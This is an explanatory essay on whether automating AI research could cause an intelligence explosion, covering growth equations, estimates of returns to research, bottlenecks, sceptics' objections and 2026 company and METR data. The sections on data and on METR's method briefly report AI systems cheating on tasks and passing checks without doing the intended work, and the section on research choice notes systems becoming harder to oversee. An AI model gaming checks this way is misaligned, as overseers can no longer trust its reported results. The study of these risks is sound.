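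The example also starts at today's pace, though automation might well bring a sudden increase in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) per day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. At these rates, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, once AI systems reach expert level at similar running costs. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

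Suppose this new workforce made progress ten times as fast overnight, and r was only 0.79. Progress would start slowing at once, but the first nine doublings would take less than eight months, compared with more than three years at today's steady pace. This would count as an intelligence explosion, since years of progress would fit into months. An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a short explosion caused by the arrival of so many workers.

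We can't use the equation to estimate how large the initial jump would be. In the equation, any number of researchers can work usefully at the same time, so an infinite workforce would make infinite progress immediately. Economists have mostly tested such equations where inputs and outputs grow by a few per cent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

### How well do researchers know r?

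The model can be used to estimate r. If software quality has been growing at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research labour must equal β times the growth rate of software quality. So r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made estimates along these lines for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour and existing estimates of software progress as the output. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, and these are the 90% credible intervals:

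| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Two of the three intervals include values below 1. The interval for language models, the most relevant field, only just excludes them, and it covers only the uncertainty within the estimation model.

The data have other problems. Researchers in one field use ideas from another. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language leaves that work out, but counting every paper on vision would include many that never helped language models. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress in each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

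They also measured research input using OpenAI's spending on computing and its number of staff from 2022 to 2025. Computing grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. They gave computing a weight of about two-thirds. If staff get the remaining third, research input grew at about 1.15 a year, and r is 0.96. Changing the measure of input moved the central estimate for language models from well above the threshold to slightly below it.

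Computer chess has better data on output, because the ratings of chess programs show how strong they were at each date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which collects published estimates, gives a central estimate of 0.83 for r in chess. Chess programs are much narrower than language models, so this is not strong evidence about AI research in general. Still, a field with some of the best data gives one of the lowest estimates, which is a little worrying for people who believe r is high.

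The value of λ is also odd. Jones's model normally has λ at 1 or less, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have trouble coordinating. Chan and colleagues got 1.40 by averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. A few fields might work like that for a while, if researchers inspire one another more than they hinder one another, but Ho and Whitfill call such exponents unrealistic. They suspect that the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

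This affects the 17-month forecast. If λ is 1 and β is still 1.01, r is 0.99 and progress does not accelerate. If the estimate of 1.39 for r is right but both exponents are too high, λ could be 1 and β about 0.72, and progress would take 23 months to become ten times as fast. With λ at 0.5 and the same r, it would take 44 months. The date therefore deserves much less trust than the estimate of r.

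Correcting the known errors in estimates of r could raise or lower them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software has improved, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. But some of the improvement came from algorithms that help mainly when computing power is abundant, and crediting those gains to research alone makes r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that engineers make after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use, which makes r too low. Values above and below 1 are both plausible, so the average of the published figures deserves little weight.

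### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Papers on this subject don't all define r the same way. It can mean λ/β, but Ord writes the growth equation as dA/dt = kA^r, so his r is 1 + λ − β. Both versions have a threshold of 1, since each exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Both are 1.39 in the example of Chan and colleagues, but only because β is so close to 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, λ/β is still 1.39, while Ord's r is 1.28.

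In this equation, any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic, with a singularity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a result of using powers of A. Consider instead

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three. An exponential with the same initial growth rate would reach 100, 1,000 and 10,000 at those times.

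The doubling times show why. Under A log A, the second doubling takes roughly 1/2 as long as the first, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4, and so on. The sum of these times grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings can't fit into a finite period. In the example with r at 1.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the total can never exceed 19 months, however many doublings there are.

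AI research could follow the A log A pattern if each AI researcher's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ord thinks this is a narrow possibility, since growth could easily be slower if ideas get harder to find. He puts more weight on another reason to doubt that growth would become infinite, which is that improvements take time to feed back into research.

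### Generation time

The equations so far treat self-improvement as continuous, as if each tiny advance immediately helped produce the next. In practice, AI developers design a system, build it, and then use it to work on the next one. Ord therefore models the loop as a series of separate rounds, each with its own generation time.

If every round of self-improvement takes the same time, there can be no singularity, however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Reaching infinity by a finite date requires infinitely many rounds, so their lengths must approach zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. Adding the same amount in every round would then be enough.

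The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose that computer chips double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those chips take over designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. All the doublings take four years in total, at which point the speed is infinite. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, and points out that it requires the designers to become faster but not more intelligent.

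The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a singularity doesn't require chips to double in speed each round. If the designers in round n are n² times as fast as the first ones, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

Suppose we change Solomonoff's example so that making and testing a new chip always takes at least three months, no matter how fast the designers think. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. After four years, when the original version reaches infinity, the chips are 32 times as fast as at the start. The three-month minimum prevents the singularity, but speed still grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year, and after ten years the chips are more than 500 million times as fast as at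 the start.

Fermi's reactor shows how much generation time can matter even without a singularity. With a k of 1.0006, its neutrons doubled in number every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction needed the 0.6% of neutrons that uranium releases after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k but no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return per generation would have been the same, but the shorter generations would have made the reaction over a thousand times faster.

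Generation time differs from doubling time because one generation can contain several doublings. In Chan and colleagues' example, software quality doubles every half month by the ninth doubling. If training each new system still took three months, every generation would have to be about 64 times as good as the last to keep up. Smaller improvements between training runs could shorten generation time, though not to zero.

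Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. In his sketch of what would follow, AI at first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than before. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches some limit on how good it can get. If he is right, most of the acceleration would come while generation times were falling, and its size would depend on how far they could fall.

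This makes a literal infinity implausible, but people who have to respond to AI progress care about whether a year's worth of it arrives in five weeks, and that could happen with steep exponential growth as well as with hyperbolic growth.

### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models measure efficiency rather than intelligence. When A doubles, the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, each as able as before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But more copies can't always make up for a lack of ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

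Ability is harder to put into a growth equation because it has no natural unit. Chess programs' ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. But a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning, so the programs' strength has grown exponentially. Ord shows that switching between such scales can't create or remove a singularity, but it can make growth look faster or slower than exponential.

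Tadepalli avoids this problem by dividing AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI can get done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. The older models imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model they can't, because adding more students doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

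If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, AI finishes its share of the work almost instantly, but the remaining work is delayed until people do it. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, the speed-up is limited to tenfold only if no other work can make up for theirs. Extra work on other tasks can partly make up for it, and under Tadepalli's central assumption about how much, the maximum speed-up is around 370 times, which efficiency alone can't raise.

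If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, AI can do more and more kinds of work, but the same computers have to cover all of it, so the total amount of AI labour never grows. Because new ideas keep getting harder to find, progress then slows. Lasting acceleration therefore requires both kinds of improvement, and the slower one determines the pace. Full automation isn't necessary if the share of work left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

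Tadepalli estimates a separate value of r for each, and both have to be above 1. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because software has improved at a continuously compounded rate of 0.92 a year while research staff have grown at 0.86.

Estimating r for capability takes more steps. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Based on how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling puts about 60% of the remaining human work within AI's reach. These figures give an r of 3.45, well above the threshold for acceleration.

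The capability estimate depends on the questionable assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Some short tasks, such as deciding which research direction to pursue, may take longer to automate than many long ones. If such tasks are important and hard to work around, 3.45 is much too high.

When Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both values were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, which comes from past AI development and is very noisy. The comparison between the two values is more reliable. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so faster growth in time horizons would barely change the overall result.

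The speed of efficiency improvements is the most useful thing to measure. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by about a factor of ten.

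## What could slow or stop an intelligence explosion?

An r above 1 sustains acceleration only if nothing else in AI research runs short. Besides researchers, the work needs computing power for experiments, data, time for training runs, and people to do the parts that AI still can't. A shortage of any of these could delay, cap or prevent an intelligence explosion. So could the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which lowers r.

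### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. In their main example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind each doubling grew 18-fold. They measured that effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Across the whole US economy, research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by research effort, halved about every 13 years.

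The chip data support Good's loop. Dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research effort gives a rough estimate of r. The doubling of chip technology every two years is continuous growth of about 35% a year, and the 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is about 6.7% a year, so r for chips was about 5. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, their progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were getting harder to find. The estimate is probably too high, because it counts all the gains as the result of research, when they also required ever more expensive factories. Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply an r of only about a third for the US economy as a whole.

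Falling research productivity therefore rules out an explosion only where the technology improves more slowly than the research effort grows. AI software lies between chips and the wider economy, with estimates on both sides of that threshold. Its research effort could also grow unusually fast. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency improvements would expand the AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

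### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers soars while the computing power available for their experiments stays roughly fixed.

How much a shortage of computing would slow an intelligence explosion depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If researchers and computing are substitutes, a larger workforce can make up for scarce computing by designing better experiments and running fewer of them. If they are complements, the extra researchers mostly wait for results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of labour relative to computing rises by 1%, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing to labour by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

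Suppose that labour and computing are equally important at the start, and that a company then multiplies its labour but not its computing. The standard formula gives these increases in effective research effort:

| σ | 100 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | no limit |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 88 times | 512 times |
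| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase | no increase |

Complements always limit how fast research can become, but the limit can be very high. Research could at most double in speed if σ is 0.5, but it could become much more than ten times as fast if σ is 0.9.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if labour and computing are substitutes, the feedback loop depends on the familiar condition, an r above 1. If they are complements, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find this way, even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

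They then tried to estimate σ from what AI companies had bought. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to staff. The companies increased computing per employee by proportionally more than the relative price had changed, giving a σ of 2.58. By this estimate, labour and computing are strong substitutes.

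The second version of the model counts experiments instead of computing power. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be close to the scale of the leading models, so experiments become more expensive as those models grow. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a falling share of their money on staff. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

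The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. The second relies on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

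People who expect an explosion reply that experiments don't have to be large. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, the same computers can run a thousand times as many experiments, but this gain happens only once. To avoid the bottleneck permanently, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small experiments as the leading models grew.

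*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers three shortages of computing that could hold up progress: for experiments, for running the AI researchers, and for training their successors. Tadepalli left experiment and training bottlenecks out of his simulations, so his results are too favourable to an explosion if either is severe.

Even a severe shortage of computing would not rule out an intelligence explosion that included hardware, since AI could help design and make more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for software, about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are subjective, but their order makes sense because producing more chips directly relieves the shortage. A fixed supply of computing is therefore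 a serious objection to a software-driven explosion, and a reason to expect delay in one that also involves hardware.

### Data and feedback

Language models first learned mainly from text written by people. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI systems that are better at a task than they are.

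Machine-checkable feedback avoids both problems. An AI system makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful methods more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked answer. This has been very effective in mathematics and programming, where checks are fast and take few resources. In biology, an experiment on living cells can take weeks and give an ambiguous result, and there is no automatic check for whether a political strategy is wise.

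*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research is more like mathematics than biology. Patel notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He says that in every field with checkable answers and plenty of practice, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years, and he expects the same in AI research.

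Some AI research fits this description. An agent can change the code that trains a small model and find out within hours whether training got faster. But finding out whether a new research direction will improve the next generation of large models may take months and a great deal of computing, so the data problem becomes the computing problem again. Systems can also learn to pass a check without doing what the check's designers wanted, and Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks.

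The recent results in mathematics have greatly weakened the claim that AI will stall when it runs out of human examples. Scarce data now seems more likely to make progress uneven, with the fastest gains in fields where answers are easy to check. A software-driven explosion could still start, but its benefits might take longer to reach fields such as medicine.

### Tasks that resist automation

Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how far the slow parts of a job hold back the whole. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast,

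overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to science. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Making that 40% instantaneous would raise the figure to just 1.67. Duraisamy admits the calculation is simplistic because it assumes the bottlenecks stay the same.

That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. If people have to do 10% of AI research this year and that share halves every year, the maximum speed-up is 10 times this year, 20 times next year and 160 times in four years. The speed-up always has a limit, but the limit rises as quickly as automation advances.

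*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, where progress in one raises productivity in others. Better technology makes further research more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a mathematical singularity within six years.

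Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that a few hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, but their model can't show that companies will automate those tasks in time. Their result also depends on feedback from hardware and the wider economy, so it doesn't show that software alone would be enough. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies much the same gap for research in general. The speed-up in any field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

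### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps can't begin until others have finished. For example, extra AI researchers don't shorten a three-month training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies can get around this by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, or by making training more efficient so that a new model reaches a given level of ability sooner. Nobody knows how far either method can go.

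The same problem affects sequences of experiments. Suppose a project requires twelve two-week experiments, and researchers need each result to design the next experiment. The project will take 24 weeks whether it has ten researchers or ten million. More chips would let the researchers run more projects at once, but only faster chips or better methods would let them finish this one sooner.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that the standard growth models ignore limits on how much research can be done in parallel. If any number of researchers could work usefully at once, enough engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. In reality, they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

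Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which covers all the tools that help researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples are an accurate simulator of a factory and software that manages teams of AI agents. The amount of useful research is then limited either by the number of researchers or by how many of them the tools can put to use at once, whichever is lower. Even if r is above 1, the outcome depends on how quickly these tools improve:

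- If they keep up with the growth of the research workforce, the explosion happens as in the standard model.
- If they improve faster than the technology under study but more slowly than the workforce, the explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A new copy of an AI researcher starts with everything the original knew, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

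A company also couldn't skip the thinking and try every possible model at once. Trammell imagines a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each of which is a single bit. Just storing every possible version would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Trammell thinks the world has usually been short of researchers rather than of ways to use them together, so history is a poor guide to how tight the limit on parallel work would be. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Until someone does this on a large scale, the limit is a good reason to distrust precise dates for an explosion, but a weak reason to think one impossible. Trammell still expects automated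 research to produce a technological explosion.

### Physical limits

Better technology could in principle weaken all these bottlenecks, but it can't remove the limits set by physics and mathematics. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and no signal can travel faster than light. Some tasks also require a minimum number of steps. For example, sorting a million items by comparing two at a time takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 19 million, so even a superhuman programmer could barely reduce the number of comparisons.

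Nobody knows the equivalent minimum for intelligence, but today's AI may be far from it. A child learns a language from about a hundred million words or fewer, while leading AI models train on trillions. The comparison is imperfect because evolution had already shaped the child's brain, but it suggests that AI could learn much more efficiently than it does now.

A limit eventually turns explosive growth into an S-curve. Ord gives the simplest example, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, in which the second term hardly matters at first but stops growth as A approaches K. If K were a million times the current level, A could double about 20 times. In the earlier example from Chan and colleagues, progress was ten times as fast after nine doublings. Physical limits therefore rule out a mathematical singularity but leave plenty of room for an intelligence explosion, unless AI is already close to them.

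### Objections to the whole idea

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that human intelligence depends on the body, environment and culture in which a brain works, and that most human problem-solving ability is stored in books, tools and institutions. He added that no individual genius has ever designed a mind more intelligent than their own, and that building one would take a whole civilisation. In his view, improving only an AI system's "brain" would soon stop helping because its surroundings would limit it.

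On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly objects to treating intelligence as a single dimension, like loudness, that engineers can keep turning up. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that most important tasks depend on knowledge at least as much as on computing power. Since knowledge of one field can't replace knowledge of another, it predicts many different AIs instead of one that is better than people at everything.

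These arguments are good against a machine that becomes all-powerful by thinking in isolation, but weaker against a software-driven explosion, which requires AI to excel at one kind of work in a setting that already exists. Automated AI researchers would have the same papers, code and computers as human ones. The prediction of many separate AIs has also been inaccurate so far, since one general-purpose model can now translate documents, write software and prove theorems.

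Chollet's other main argument is that science already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he judged that scientific progress had been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. Each field uses up its easy discoveries, and larger communities find it harder to share what they know.

This resembles the finding of Bloom and his colleagues, and it has the same weakness as an argument against an explosion. Even if r is below 1 for science as a whole, it could be above 1 for AI software. A discovery in physics also doesn't create more physicists, whereas a more efficient AI model lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers. Chollet was right that self-improvement doesn't always lead to an explosion, but his examples lack the feedback that would make one most likely, in which progress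 adds more researchers.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) puts the burden of proof on those who claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This would require rapid growth through many rounds of improvement. He argues that Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defended the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, failed to give enough evidence for such growth. He cites diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits as reasons to doubt it. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in performance, as with the ratings of chess programs.

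The chess example is weaker than it looks, since a steady rise in ratings means exponential growth in playing strength. But Thorstad's main complaint was fair, because Chalmers had little data to support his proportionality thesis. Researchers have since estimated r. Their estimates give the growth assumption some empirical support, but not enough to justify confidence. Thorstad's conclusion is also compatible with a smaller explosion. AI research could make a decade of progress in one year and then slow down, without making AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

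### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Some sceptics accept that AI is improving itself but doubt that the effect is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expected at least a year of rapid progress but no fast takeoff. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

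We can interpret this using Fermi's reactor. If a loop needs to be five times stronger to sustain itself, each improvement leads to further improvements only a fifth as large. A gain of 1 then leads to further gains of 0.2, 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25. If the loop needs to be ten times stronger, the total is 1.11. On this reading, the loop currently adds between 11% and 25% to the progress from other sources, which is useful but far from explosive.

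Naam's first argument, in Smith's summary, is that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, which he bases on OpenAI's own data. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, partly agrees, saying that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. But he still expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI's weaknesses in research will disappear as they did in mathematics. The length of the tasks AI can do has been growing quickly, so Naam's argument is much stronger against an explosion in 2027 than against one in the 2030s.

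His second argument is that AI research has diminishing returns, so each increase in AI capability speeds up research by less than the one before. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November 2026, estimating that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but the history of chips shows that it doesn't rule one out. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce would grow fast enough to compensate.

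Naam also argues that maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially more computing and money. This has been true so far, so progress could slow if investment stopped growing before AI had automated most of the research. After full automation, better software would supply the extra labour without extra spending. It would not supply the extra computing for experiments, though, so the strength of the objection would then depend on how much limited computing holds back research, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

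Finally, Naam saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating. Of his arguments, this is the one that later evidence has weakened most. Garicano and Imas found that progress had accelerated, although each further unit of it cost more. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

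A single doubling of the pace makes Naam's estimate harder to extend into the future, because the estimate is for a loop in which people still do much of the work. As AI takes over more tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the research, so the loop should get stronger. But one doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since the speedup from AI could happen once and then level off. Naam says he could be wrong, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and calls for better data.

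## How far has AI taken over AI research, and what do researchers expect?

AI companies hold most of the data that Naam asked for, and in 2026 some of them published part of it. The published data cover lines of code, finished tasks and researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI. An intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which is harder to measure.

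### What the companies report

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of its code, up from the low single digits in early 2025. The figure covers only approved code that went into production, and only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated that the share is 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

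A count of lines can't measure how much of the planning AI did, since an engineer may have specified the code in detail. Anthropic published a closer measure in September. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of its research and development work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Presumably a person sets the goal and judges the result, while AI chooses the steps and carries them out. If an engineer corrects the AI at each step, the work shouldn't count, even if AI writes every line. Deciding what counts as high-level supervision takes judgement, so the rise is more informative than the level, provided that Anthropic used the same standard both times.

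OpenAI and Google have described their use of AI more loosely. In statements that METR published in May, OpenAI said that agents able to run code help to train, evaluate and secure its future models, and Google said that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code. Staff could use AI this widely even if it finished very little work alone. In September, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, an account of AI's effect on its research. Chan and colleagues still consider the companies' voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven, so we can't yet say which company has automated the most.

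More code also doesn't mean proportionally more progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks even this was somewhat high. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited its own research showing that people's answers to such questions are badly calibrated.

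### Carrying out research and choosing it

Anthropic's tests suggest that AI is now better than skilled people at some well-specified research tasks, but worse at deciding which tasks are worth doing.

In one test, which the company repeats for every new model, Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how wasteful the original code was, so it is weak evidence of how much faster real training could become. The comparison with people is more useful because they did the same task.

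In a more open-ended test, Claude agents had to find out whether a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

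To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whose step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April.

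The 64% doesn't show that AI has overtaken researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had made a mistake. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, AI would win more than half of all decisions only if more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions were mistakes. The test is good evidence that Claude's judgement has improved, and fairly good evidence that it was still worse than a researcher's.

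Other tests find gaps. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document on the model's abilities and risks. It reports that the model fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues also cite the card as evidence that recent systems have become harder to oversee, which is worrying when AI does a growing share of the work with only high-level supervision. In November, the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

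Anthropic has already run into the kind of bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes. The company says that people can't review code as fast as Claude now writes it, and that its staff have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

### How METR measures time horizons

Each company's figures depend on its own definitions, so outsiders rely heavily on METR, which gives the same tasks to models from many developers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

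1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

One way to write such a curve is

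p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on half of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, a third at 32-hour tasks and 80% at four-hour tasks.

A 16-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't imply that AI can do any job that takes a person 16 hours. The people METR times are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the task, so an employee who already knew the code would often be faster.

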